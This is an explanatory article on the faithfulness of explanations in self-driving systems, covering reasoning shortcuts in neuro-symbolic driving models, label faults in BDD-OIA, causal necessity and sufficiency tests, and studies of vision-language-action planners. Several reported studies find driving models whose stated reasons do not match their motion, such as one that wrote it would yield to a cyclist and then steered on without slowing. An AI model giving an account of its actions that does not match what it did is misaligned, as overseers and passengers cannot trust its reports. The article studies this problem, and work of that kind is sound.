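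| True scene | Intended | Pedestrians count as red lights | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Red light | Red light | Pedestrian |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light |
| Both | Both | Red light | Both |

The problem is worse with real recordings, which seldom contain every combination. If pedestrians in the training data cross only on red, the network may map "pedestrian only" to any combination, and the number of possible maps rises to $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 = 36$. In nine of these, "pedestrian only" becomes "neither", and the car drives at the pedestrian.

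For BDD-OIA, which has 4 actions and 21 predicates, the count in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* is roughly $10^{903}$. The exact figure means little because real street scenes do not meet the formula's assumptions, but the action labels alone clearly cannot determine what the predicates mean.

### The ambulance

A shortcut doesn't make the action worse as long as the rules and the kinds of scene stay the same. The 2023 paper shows the danger by reusing the predicates in an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people.

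Suppose the ambulance uses the network that counts pedestrians as red lights. When someone is crossing, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, and the ambulance ignores the light under the new emergency rule. It then drives into the person on the crossing, even though the rule is sensible and the engine has applied it properly.

Of the 27 maps, 15 would send the ambulance at a pedestrian in at least one scene. Another eight would only make it stop needlessly at red lights with an empty crossing. The remaining four give the right emergency action every time. (A trained network is not equally likely to end up with each map, so these are not odds.)

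The problem extends beyond ambulances. One of the main attractions of a rulebook is that people can edit a rule when the law changes, but any edit that treats red lights and pedestrians differently works only if the network distinguishes between them.

### Remedies on the same count

Each remedy removes some of the 27 maps. The table shows how many translations it leaves open for each scene:

| Training | Neither | Red light only | Pedestrian only | Both | Maps left |
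|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions only | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Ambulance actions as well | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Distinct scenes must stay distinct | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Pedestrian predicate labelled | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both predicates labelled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the ambulance task to training works because a red light with an empty crossing then calls for "stop" in one task and "go" in the other, and only one combination of predicate values fits both. When a pedestrian is present, both tasks call for "stop" whatever the light shows, so the red-light predicate can still be wrong. This training also requires collecting examples of the right action in emergencies.

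Labelling the pedestrian predicate leaves the same four maps. The ambulance's emergency action depends only on whether there is a pedestrian, so a record of that action gives the same information as a pedestrian label.

Engineers can add a second network that must rebuild the image from the predicates, which is impossible if different scenes produce the same predicates. This rules out the map that counts pedestrians as red lights, but not the one that swaps the names, because a consistent swap loses no information. Rebuilding a street scene is also much harder than rebuilding a picture of a digit. With pedestrian labels as well, two maps remain, the intended one and one in which the red-light predicate is wrong whenever a pedestrian is present.

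Engineers can also restrict what each predicate may depend on, which researchers call disentanglement. If the red-light predicate depends only on the traffic light and the pedestrian predicate only on the crossing, only the intended map fits data that contain all four scenes. If the data lack scenes with a pedestrian and a green light, a second map also fits, in which the pedestrian predicate is never true.

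### Shortcuts that networks actually learn

The count measures only what training permits, but experiments in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* suggest that networks also do not tend towards the intended map. In one experiment, networks received three bits and learned only from a label for whether the number of ones was odd. The data contained every combination of bits. The researchers trained 30 near-perfect networks with each of three methods, including DeepProbLog, and all 90 had learned a shortcut.

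In another experiment, the networks learned from pairs of handwritten digits and their sums. Between 83% and 100% of them learned a shortcut, depending on the method. None did when the researchers made the networks process each digit separately. Two fours then get the same reading, which has to be four because the two readings must add up to eight.

This remedy failed when the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. DeepProbLog then had an F1 score of 85.1% for the sums but 0.1% for the digits. The researchers tried rebuilding the images, labelling two of the ten digits, and adding an entropy penalty, which pushes the network to use all the digits about equally often. None of these improved DeepProbLog's digit score by itself, but together they raised it to 96.2%.

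On a small set of digit pairs, DeepProbLog's F1 score for identifying the digits was 0% when it learned only from sums and 37.6% when it learned only from products. Learning from both, the counterpart of the ambulance remedy, raised the score to 99.8%.

### Action and predicate scores on driving scenes

Road scenes are harder. BDD-OIA has labels for its predicates, so researchers can train a network on the actions and then check the predicates too. The 2023 researchers did this, and Marconato and colleagues did it again in 2024 to test BEARS, their method for making networks less certain of ambiguous predicates. Bortolotti and colleagues used SDD-OIA, a synthetic version of the dataset from their benchmark suite, rsbench. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested training with prototypes, which are typical examples of each predicate. The table gives F1 scores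 for DeepProbLog with different kinds of training:

| Experiments | Training | Actions | Predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Actions only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| 2023 | Actions, with an entropy penalty | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| 2023 | Actions and predicate labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| 2023 | Predicate labels only | 64.8% | 60.3% |
| BEARS, 2024 | Actions only | 72% | 34% |
| rsbench, 2024 (synthetic scenes) | Actions only | 80% | 49% |
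| Prototypes, 2025 | Actions only | 61% | 8% |
| Prototypes, 2025 | Actions and prototypes | 41% | 16% |

Every network trained only on actions predicted actions much better than predicates. But rows from different years are not comparable. DeepProbLog trained on BDD-OIA's actions has predicate scores of 39.4%, 34% and 8%, probably because the researchers used different networks and may have averaged the scores differently.

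In the 2023 results, which give the clearest picture, labels raised the predicate score by about 21 points and lowered the action score by three to seven. Without labels, a network can use its red-light output for anything that calls for a stop, which may well help it choose actions. For some actions, the network reported a single combination of predicates in place of all the true ones, so any explanation built from those predicates would have been the same every time.

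Accurate predicates need not reduce action accuracy, though. A concept bottleneck model in the same comparison scored 70.8% for actions and 62.1% for predicates. It had no written rules, and it learned unnamed concepts alongside the labelled ones. The unnamed concepts may account for its action score, in which case an explanation that mentions only the labelled ones would be incomplete.

### BEARS: uncertainty about ambiguous predicates

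With BEARS, Marconato and colleagues aim to make the network's predictions for a predicate uncertain whenever the training data leave the predicate's meaning open, so that people know not to trust them. They do not try to remove shortcuts.

BEARS trains several networks one after another. Each new network $t$ maximizes

$$\log p_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_t(C \mid x)\,\|\,\bar{p}(C \mid x)\bigr) + \gamma_2\, H\bigl(p_t(C \mid x)\bigr).$$

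The term $\log p_t(y \mid x)$ rewards predicting the right action $y$. The $D_{\text{KL}}$ term rewards predicates that differ from $\bar{p}$, the average over the networks so far, and $H$ rewards uncertainty within the new network. The weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much these rewards count. The system then averages the networks' predicates.

Suppose that one network labels every reason to stop as a red light, another labels every reason as a pedestrian, and both always stop correctly. When someone is crossing, averaging their outputs gives each predicate a probability of 0.5, but "stop" still has a probability of 1 because both networks give it 1. An engine that words its explanations according to these scores could then print "the light may be red or someone may be on the crossing", which is true. With either network alone, it would have presented one hazard as certain.

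On BDD-OIA, BEARS lowered the average calibration error of DeepProbLog's predicates from 0.84 to 0.58. An ordinary ensemble, which is diversified without regard to the rules, lowered it to 0.79. For the predicates behind going and stopping as a group, BEARS lowered the error from 0.75 to 0.14. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* reports much lower errors both with and without BEARS, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the set-up, but the error was lower with BEARS in both comparisons.

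An error of 0.58 is still very large, and BEARS does not identify what a doubtful predicate actually responds to. It also multiplies the training time by the number of networks, usually five to ten. Its most practical use may be choosing what to label. In a test with coloured shapes, the researchers started with ten labelled red squares and requested more labels for the objects the networks were least certain about. Predicate accuracy passed 90% within 50 requests. It levelled off at about 75% when they chose objects at random or used the uncertainty of a single network.

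### The ambulance test in rsbench

Bortolotti and colleagues built SDD-OIA because BDD-OIA is poorly suited to testing a network under changed conditions. Their program picks an action, then a combination of predicates that leads to it, and then draws a three-dimensional traffic scene to match. For the ambulance test, they kept the predicates and changed the rules. These are the F1 scores:

| Method | Actions | Predicates | Actions in the ambulance test |
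|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80% | 49% | 62% |
| Logic Tensor Networks (fuzzy logic) | 82% | 46% | 72% |
| Concept bottleneck, about 700 labelled examples | 60% | 61% | 45% |
| Ordinary neural network | 93% | 44% | 47% |
| Network using CLIP, a general image model | 90% | 43% | 81% |

DeepProbLog's 18-point drop is good evidence that shortcuts do harm. DeepProbLog applies the new rules exactly, and the scenes are designed to follow them, so the additional errors must come from the predicates.

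The rest of the table is harder to interpret. The network using CLIP had the lowest predicate score but did best in the ambulance test, while the concept bottleneck had the highest predicate score but did worst. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the bottleneck's poor actions to a final layer too simple for these rules. The ordinary network and the one using CLIP have no predicates of their own, so the researchers had to estimate them from internal features, which adds noise. An average over all the predicates may also be the wrong measure, because the ambulance depends most on a few of them and the average can be high even when the pedestrian predicate is poor.

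The suite includes a program, countrss, that counts shortcuts before anyone trains a network. It considers a narrower set of maps than the formula above. For the three-bit task, it finds 24 shortcuts with complete data and 192 with only one training example. An engineer could use such a count to decide which recordings to collect next, although the program does not work for BDD-OIA.

### Prototypes

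Andolfi and Giunchiglia try to get by with very few labels. Their network turns each image into a point in an abstract space, and the prototype of a predicate is the average position of its labelled examples. The closer a new image lies to a prototype $\mathbf{c}_k$, the higher the score:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{c}_k \rVert^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{c}_j \rVert^2)},$$

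where $\mathbf{z}$ is the position of the image and $j$ runs over the alternatives, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Training on the actions moves the images around in this space, but each move also depends on how close the image is to each prototype. An image that resembles the labelled pedestrians is therefore harder to turn into a red light.

With one labelled image per digit, this raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for digits from 4% to 96% on the same kind of incomplete 16-pair data on which the single remedies had failed. For coloured shapes, the score rose from 25% to 94%.

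On BDD-OIA, the researchers labelled 126 images with all 21 predicates. The predicate score rose from 8% to 16%, with a spread of about 15 points. The network also collapsed fewer different scenes into the same few combinations of predicates, and the share of combinations it never predicted fell from 82% to 35%. But the action score fell from 61% to 41%, and a car that chose its actions this badly would be useless. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that images with the same predicate lie close together, which is plausible for a handwritten 4 but doubtful for "an obstacle on the left lane".

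### Faults in BDD-OIA's labels

These scores are poor partly because of the labels. BDD-OIA's crowd workers marked reasons for actions, and researchers later treated the marks as a record of what was in the scene. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two frames in which pedestrians are crossing. In one, they are the only reason to stop, and the frame has the pedestrian label. In the other, the light is also red, and the label is missing because the car was stopping for the light.

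With labels like these, a perfect pedestrian detector would be marked wrong for detecting pedestrians at red lights. A network that matched the labels would report only the red light when both were present, as happens in several of the 26 shortcuts. An ambulance that relied on this network would detect a red light but no pedestrians, and drive on. So on this dataset, labelling the pedestrian predicate can teach a network the error that labelling should prevent. Andolfi and Giunchiglia do not count how often this happens.

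They describe other faults too:

- **Timing.** One frame has the label for a rider in the way, although the rider is already far off. The label makes sense only to someone who saw the earlier frames, and the networks receive one frame at a time.
- **Contradictions.** Some images have both "move forward" and "stop" as correct actions.
- **Rare labels.** "Obstacle: person" applies to 116 of the 16,080 training frames, or 0.7%, in a dataset that Xu and colleagues chose for its busy scenes. A network that never reports a person is right in 99.3% of frames but never finds one.

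The left-turn labels are a particular problem. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* found many frames in which a left turn was allowed but the labels that would justify it were missing. Its networks learned to output false for those predicates even with full labelling.

The sources also seem to disagree about which labels mean left and which mean right. The 2023 list has 154 frames with a left-turn lane and 6,081 with a right-turn lane. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's list, which covers only the training frames (about 70% of the total), has 4,303 with a left-turn lane and 115 with a right-turn lane. The counts for a traffic light that allows the turn and for a car in front that is turning are reversed in the same way. The other counts agree after allowing for the difference in size, so one of the lists has probably swapped left and right for these three kinds of label. If the earlier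 list has the error, that could help explain the missing left-turn labels, though neither paper mentions the discrepancy.

A predicate score of about 60% therefore looks less bad than it sounds. DeepProbLog's network scored roughly the same in 2023 when it learned directly from the labels, so the remaining gap to 100% reflects faulty labels, rare predicates and hard images. The gap between 39% and 60% better measures how much training on actions alone lowers the score.

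### Detectors trained on labelled predicates

Training the detectors separately largely prevents shortcuts for common objects such as pedestrians, cars and traffic lights. If people correctly label every red light and pedestrian, and the network learns only from those labels and never from the actions, the intended mapping is the only one that fits the training data. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* likewise says that shortcuts arise when nobody labels the predicates directly. A rulebook such as AUTO-DISCERN's, which takes its facts from a separate perception system, is therefore much less exposed to shortcuts than DeepProbLog trained on actions.

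In the 2023 experiments, the network trained only on predicate labels was the worst at choosing actions. Training on both predicate labels and driving actions made up half of the shortfall without making the predicates worse, so engineers fine-tuning their detectors on driving actions should keep training on the labels too.

Labelling also takes a lot of work. Marconato and colleagues calculate that the amount of labelling needed grows with the number of possible combinations of predicates, and 21 predicates have about two million. Separate detectors should need far less, since each requires examples only of its own predicate, but someone still has to find enough examples of rare predicates. The August 2026 version of *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* still lists finding effective remedies that don't require heavy labelling as an open problem.

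A detector trained on labelled examples can also rely on the wrong cue. Image classifiers are known to use watermarks and backgrounds, and a pedestrian detector might depend on the stripes of a crossing and miss someone who steps out between parked cars. Labels don't guarantee accuracy either. CW-Net's classifier learned from 130 million labelled examples, yet about three in four of the concepts it reported were absent. Even when a predicate is right at every threshold, its score can leak other information.

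Some predicates do not correspond to an object that a person could draw a box around. Annotators must judge whether a waiting pedestrian is staying put, or whether an obstacle is the reason to stop, and they may do so by looking at what the car did, as they seem to have done for BDD-OIA.

Checking for shortcuts takes much less labeling than preventing them, because only a test set needs labels. The most useful frames are those in which the predicates have different truth values. In the example with 27 maps, checking the predicates in two kinds of frame, a red light over an empty crossing and a pedestrian on a green light, would expose 24 of the 26 shortcuts. The other two give wrong predicates only when the light is red and someone is crossing, and one of them then outputs only the red light, which matches BDD-OIA's labels.

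## Whether the stated reason accounts for what the car did

Even if every predicate is accurate, an explanation can name something true that did not cause the action. To detect this, someone has to change the supposed cause and see whether the action changes too, because comparing the explanation with the road only shows whether the description is accurate.

In a necessity test, a researcher removes only the named cause. If the car still stops, it did not need that cause. In a sufficiency test, the researcher removes every cause except the named one. If the car still stops, that cause was enough by itself. For systems that write out their reasoning before they act, the researcher can use a replacement test, which means replacing the text, keeping the camera images the same, and checking whether the car's motion follows the new text.

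Tang and colleagues set conditions for a fair test of this kind. The altered input must be one the system could plausibly receive, and the action should change when relevant content changes but not when irrelevant content does. They would judge the result by the type of manoeuvre instead of the exact path, because a planner, the car's physics and a safety override may all affect the car's movement after the reasoning step.

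### Testing the rainy junction

At the junction in the rain, the perception network gave 0.40 to a red light, 0.40 to a pedestrian and 0.30 to another obstacle. Take an engine that treats these as independent probabilities and stops the car when P(stop) exceeds a cut-off of 0.5. To remove a cause, an engineer sets its score to 0 and runs the engine again. Three predicates give only eight cases:

| Warnings kept | P(stop) | Action |
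|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.748 | Stop |
| Red light and pedestrian | 0.64 | Stop |
| Red light and obstacle | 0.58 | Stop |
| Pedestrian and obstacle | 0.58 | Stop |
| Red light only | 0.40 | Go |
| Pedestrian only | 0.40 | Go |
| Obstacle only | 0.30 | Go |
| None | 0 | Go |

The explanation "Stopping because the light is red" fails both tests. Without the red light, P(stop) is still 0.58 and the car stops. With only the red light, P(stop) is 0.40 and the car goes. The red light did contribute, though. If the engineer removes both the red light and the pedestrian, P(stop) falls to 0.30 and the car drives on.

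The more cautious explanation, "the light may be red or someone may be on the crossing", passes both tests because the car stops when it has only those two warnings and drives on when they are removed. But either of the other two pairs of warnings would also pass, so the tests do not single out one explanation.

The result also depends on what the engineer removes. Suppose the dark figure at the kerb had produced both the pedestrian score and the red-light score. Removing the figure would then reduce both scores to 0, and the car would go. If only the figure were left, the two scores would combine to give 0.64, and the car would stop. The figure would therefore pass both tests as a single reason, although neither predicate passes alone. An engineer could find this reason by testing the camera image, but not by testing only the engine's scores.

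Replacing the explanation to see whether the action changes would not test its faithfulness here. The engine chooses the action before it picks the sentence, so replacing the sentence never changes what the car does. The sentence can still be faithful, since it is meant to report the calculation, not take part in it. The test makes sense only for text that is supposed to help determine the action.

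### Several causes at once

The necessity test gives an odd result when the car has more than one sufficient reason to stop. In daylight, with a red light at 0.96 and a pedestrian at 0.95, the car would stop for either one alone. Removing just one of them doesn't change what the car does, so neither would count as responsible under a test that removes one cause at a time.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing sets of causes. A sufficient explanation is a set that reproduces the outcome when everything else is removed, and a necessary explanation is a set whose removal changes the outcome. Both must be minimal, meaning no smaller part of the set would do.

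In their example, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track with obstacles and crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 are still there. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it. (Removing obstacle 6 would too, but that is hardly informative, so the researchers don't allow it in their experiments.) *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, an earlier paper by the same group (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026), covered only sufficient explanations, which help an engineer reproduce a failure but don't show how to prevent it.

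Yaacov and colleagues also use a measure called the degree of responsibility. For each cause, it is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. At the rainy junction, the answer depends on the cut-off, even though the scores and the action stay the same:

| Cut-off for P(stop) | Enough to stop the car | Removal that lets the car go | Responsibility of each warning |
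|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | All three | Any one | 1 |
| 0.5 | Any two | Any two | 1/2 |
| 0.0099 | Any one | All three | 1/3 |

The cut-off in the last row, 0.0099, follows from penalties of 100 for wrongly going and 1 for wrongly stopping. With a cut-off of 0.7, the car would have gone if the light had scored 0, so the red light passes the necessity test. With a cut-off of 0.0099, the red light alone would have been enough to stop the car. An engineer who changes the penalties therefore changes which explanations are right, without editing any rule.

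A sufficient set seems better to report to a passenger, because it includes enough to account for the stop. If several sets tie, the engine can choose the one most likely to include a real hazard, here the red light and the pedestrian, with a probability of 0.64. In the daylight case, it could list the light first and add that the car would also have stopped for the pedestrian. An engineer trying to reduce needless braking in rain wants the necessary sets instead. At a cut-off of 0.5, the car would still stop if the engineer corrected only the red-light score, so a log that listed the red light as the reason would have led the engineer to make the wrong repair.

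These checks take little computation for a rule engine, which only has to repeat some arithmetic. Testing each of 21 predicates by itself takes 21 more runs, although testing every combination would take about two million. The checks take far more computation when the system is a black box. On tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles, Yaacov and colleagues needed between 52 and 2,305 simulated drives to find one necessary explanation, depending on the track, which was always fewer than they would have needed to try the sets one by one. An accident investigator would have time for this, but a car would not while driving.

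### How far "faithful by construction" reaches

People who build rule engines and concept bottlenecks often call their explanations faithful by construction, since the action follows only from the rules or concepts. This is a fair claim about the engine, but a passenger wants to know why the car moved as it did, which also depends on other parts of the car.

The neural network produces its scores before the reasoning engine runs. The engine can correctly report that the red light scored 0.40, but it has no record of whether the light, its reflection on the wet road or the figure at the kerb produced that score.

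The car's actions also depend on parts that come after the one that gives the reason. NS-Plan's decoder adds a learned correction to the path, and the car with CW-Net stopped for a cyclist because of a backup braking system that CW-Net had no information about. Controls can also prevent a stop. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) discusses the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the preliminary accident report, the car was travelling at 43 mph when it first detected the pedestrian, about six seconds before impact. It classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. With 1.3 seconds and at most about 25 metres left, the system determined that it needed to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied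 on the safety driver, whom the system was not designed to alert.

If this car had had a reasoning engine with a perfect justification tree, the engine could have printed "Braking because something is in the car's path". That explanation would have been faithful to the engine's decision, but the car would not have been braking.

An engineer can expose such gaps by running the same necessity test on the engine and on the whole car, then comparing the results. In CW-Net's cyclist case, setting the cyclist score to 0 would presumably have changed nothing, while taking the cyclist off the road would have let the car continue. When the results differ like this, something outside the engine caused the difference. The log should also record both the command the engine issued and the command that reached the brakes, because an explanation of the engine's command can't explain why the brakes received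 a different one.

### Reconciling explanations from every subsystem

Gilpin proposes making every part of the car explain its behavior and then reconciling the explanations. Gilpin blames the Uber crash on a failure of communication between subsystems, and models the remedy on human organizations, in which committee members check each other's work.

In the proposed design, the camera system, the lidar and the controls for steering, power and braking each have a monitor. Each monitor translates its subsystem's output into simple symbolic statements, checks them against commonsense rules, and passes on a judgement with its reasons. A synthesizer program finds disagreements and settles them by a fixed order of priorities: the passengers' safety, how safe they feel, their comfort, and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first priority. The passengers count as safe if the car keeps a steady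 speed and direction and there is no threat, defined as a large moving object nearby.

Gilpin recreated the Uber crash in a simulator. The camera monitor flagged its subsystem as unreasonable because the subsystem had given one object incompatible labels: vehicle, bicycle and unknown. The lidar monitor reported a large moving object that the car should avoid. The controls monitor detected no problem with the car's fast, straight driving. The synthesizer discounted the camera output, relied on the lidar output, and recommended that the car veer and slow down.

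This would have been good advice, but it doesn't explain what the car did. The real car failed to brake because Uber had disabled the braking, and no monitor in the simulation reported that. A system like this can reconcile only what its monitors observe, so engineers would have to add monitors for overrides and disabled functions. The monitors also infer a subsystem's reasons from its output, so their statements may be rationalizations. The definition of safety is also a problem, because braking hard for a pedestrian violates its requirement of steady speed.

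Gilpin also tested whether the synthesizer could find errors. In recorded scenes from nuScenes, half of the objects in each frame received a wrong label or a distorted size. These are averages over ten runs with 18,538 labelled objects:

| How the system settles disagreements | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reports every monitor's complaint | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
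| It always trusts one chosen subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| It puts safety first | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Reconciling the monitors clearly helped to detect mislabelled objects. However, Gilpin inserted these errors artificially, and finding a wrong label is easier than finding out why a car moved. The simplest part of the proposal is that every subsystem able to move the car should leave a readable record, and this may also be the most useful part for an accident investigation.

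### Replacing a driving model's reasoning

The replacement test does apply to VLAs, which write their reasons before they produce the motion. *VLADriveBench* used it in the CARLA simulator on ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. Before ORION plans a path, it answers three rounds of questions about what the scene looks like, which objects matter and what to do. To check the method, *VLADriveBench* first replaced each model's text with an identical copy. The planned motion did not change in any of 24 experiments.

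They then put Alpamayo-1.5 on an empty city street and inserted text about a pedestrian or a stopped car that was not there. In seven runs of 38 steps each, the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds shrank by 0.35 metres for the pedestrian and 0.39 for the car. Text that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the simulated car drove on with the text about a stopped car, it was 20 metres behind its usual position after 5.9 seconds. Alpamayo-R1 showed the same effects, but they were three to five times weaker.

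The opposite test combined a real obstacle with text describing the road as clear. Alpamayo-1.5 had stopped in all these scenes when it used its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four runs out of four, and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. It stopped every time for a stationary car filling the lane, whatever text it was given. The text could therefore override the images when the obstacle was small or off to the side, which is also when an error in the text would be most dangerous.

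ORION's motion also changed, but not because of what the text meant. A passage that ORION had written while braking shortened the planned distance in 82% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order had almost exactly the same effect, and the word "depicts", repeated, had nearly twice the effect. A simple replacement test would have correctly found that ORION's text influences its driving, even though what the text said was not the reason for the change.

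Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, guarded against this by also paraphrasing each text. They counted only how much further the path moved than it did with a paraphrase, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. They tested the same three models and AutoVLA, which outputs text and motion as one sequence of tokens. The scenes came from recorded drives, 799 from DriveLM and 349 from an NVIDIA collection, and they ran each test with three random seeds. The table shows the average shift of the planned path in metres:

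| Model and data | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
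| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more when their reasoning text was removed than when it was changed to give a different decision, so the presence of reasoning mattered more than its content. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the text's meaning in all three tests that changed the stated decision, but the largest effect was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

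In the bottom row, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text barely moved the path, while giving the model false text moved it by more than half a metre. A plausible explanation is that the model's own text usually repeats information already in the images, so deleting it changes little, while false text conflicts with the images. If so, the text, like the red light at the rainy junction, can affect the action, but the model would usually have done the same without it.

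### Comparing the stated action with the motion

A simpler check compares a model's unedited text with its planned motion. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model's text described a move left or right and checked which side its planned path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and in 66 of 74 on the NVIDIA data. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both about the rate expected by chance.

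The researchers judged only the end of the path, which probably makes the Alpamayo models look worse than they are. These models often describe small movements, such as a nudge to the right around a stopped truck. On a road that bends to the left, a car can make that nudge and still end up to the left of where it started. Judging the end of the path works much better for a turn at a junction than for a nudge within a lane.

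Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAY THE SAME, ACT DIFFERENTLY*, looked at stopping instead. They gave a language model only the text that Alpamayo-1.5 had written for each of 1,181 clips, and asked it to predict whether the planned path would come to a stop within 6.4 seconds. It was right for 84.3% of the clips. Always predicting that the car would keep going would have been right for 75.5%, since only 24.5% of the paths came to a stop. The text was still informative, because the path came to a stop in 64% of cases when the language model predicted a stop, compared with 6% when it predicted that the car would keep going.

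The texts were too general to show whether they accounted for what the car did. There were only 258 different texts, and 36.9% of the clips had one that also appeared with the opposite outcome. The most common text, about keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, accompanied 245 paths from 10 to 208 metres long. Feng and colleagues also showed that altered camera images can make the planned path collide with another road user while the text stays identical, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the motion is safe.

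A match between a model's text and its motion is weak evidence that the text accounts for the motion. *VLADriveBench* checked whether each model's stated intention to speed up, slow down or keep going fitted its motion. ORION's did so between 74% and 100% of the time as it approached an obstacle or signal, although its motion did not depend on what the text meant. Presumably the text and the motion both responded to the same images. Alpamayo-1.5's figure fell as low as 13% for a stopped car 10 to 20 metres ahead, although its text did influence the motion. Part of the mismatch arose because Alpamayo braked early and was already crawling while its text still called for slowing down.

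### Changing the scene

Researchers can also run a necessity test on a VLA by removing the object it named. Manalu and colleagues erased such objects from the camera images, along with their shadows and reflections, then reran Alpamayo-1.5 on 157 cases, Alpamayo-R1 on 164 and AutoVLA on 104. None of the new texts mentioned the missing object, which is good evidence that the models' stated reasons depend on what the cameras show. The planned path did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left for another vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same.

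*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes, and had Gemini judge whether each model's text and path responded to the hazard. Alpamayo-1.5 responded in its text in 16.9% of the scenes and in its path in 15.4%, but it both mentioned the hazard and acted because of it in only 4.6%. In one scene, it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

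Foutter and colleagues had trained their own planner to keep its text and motion consistent. It responded to the hazard in both text and motion in 7.6% of the 66 scenes, which they describe as 1.6 times Alpamayo's result. That is five scenes against three, too few to show that the training helped. The more informative result is that every model missed nearly all the hazards, although none of them had trained on generated images.

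Their larger experiment is stronger evidence that consistency can improve. A program called Pinocchio checks five links in each output, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the path fits the stated reason. On about 20,000 recorded scenes from Germany, all five links held in 43.4% of outputs from a planner trained only to follow human paths. When Pinocchio's verdicts were part of the training reward, the share rose to 61.4%, while the average path error grew slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data and also judged the results, so some of the gain may only be closer agreement with Gemini. Gemini's judgments matched those of most human annotators on 87% to 95% of a sample, depending on the link.

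To see whether better driving comes with better explanations, an annotator compared the texts from two versions of Alpamayo, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 scenes. The later version often planned a more accurate path even when its text was no better or was worse.

### Where the studies agree and clash

All of these studies found that a VLA can write a sensible reason that does not account for its motion. Two tested ORION, one in simulation and the other on recorded drives, and both found that the meaning of its text hardly affected its motion. Both also found that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to meaning more consistently than Alpamayo-R1. *VLADriveBench* suggests that reinforcement learning is the likely cause, since the released version of R1 did not have it. But it also reports that Alpamayo-1.5 has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the comparison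 does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Studies disagree about how strongly Alpamayo-1.5's text affects its driving. In *VLADriveBench* the effect was strong enough to cause crashes, while Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) goes further and calls the reasoning of driving VLAs decorative. It inserted instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate into the same scene, and the paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either its camera images or a record of its recent motion.

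Much of this disagreement probably comes from the test conditions. Alpamayo learned from real roads, and CARLA's artificial images may be harder for it to interpret, which would make it rely more on the text. The CARLA researchers say their effects are probably upper limits. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings in the format the model was built for, so their smaller effects are a better guide to ordinary driving.

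However, comparing these effects with that of blanking every camera makes them look smaller than they are. Blanking every camera is about the most drastic change possible, so even a fifth of its effect can be serious. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could make the car stop on a crossing instead of before it.

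### Whether any test can settle faithfulness

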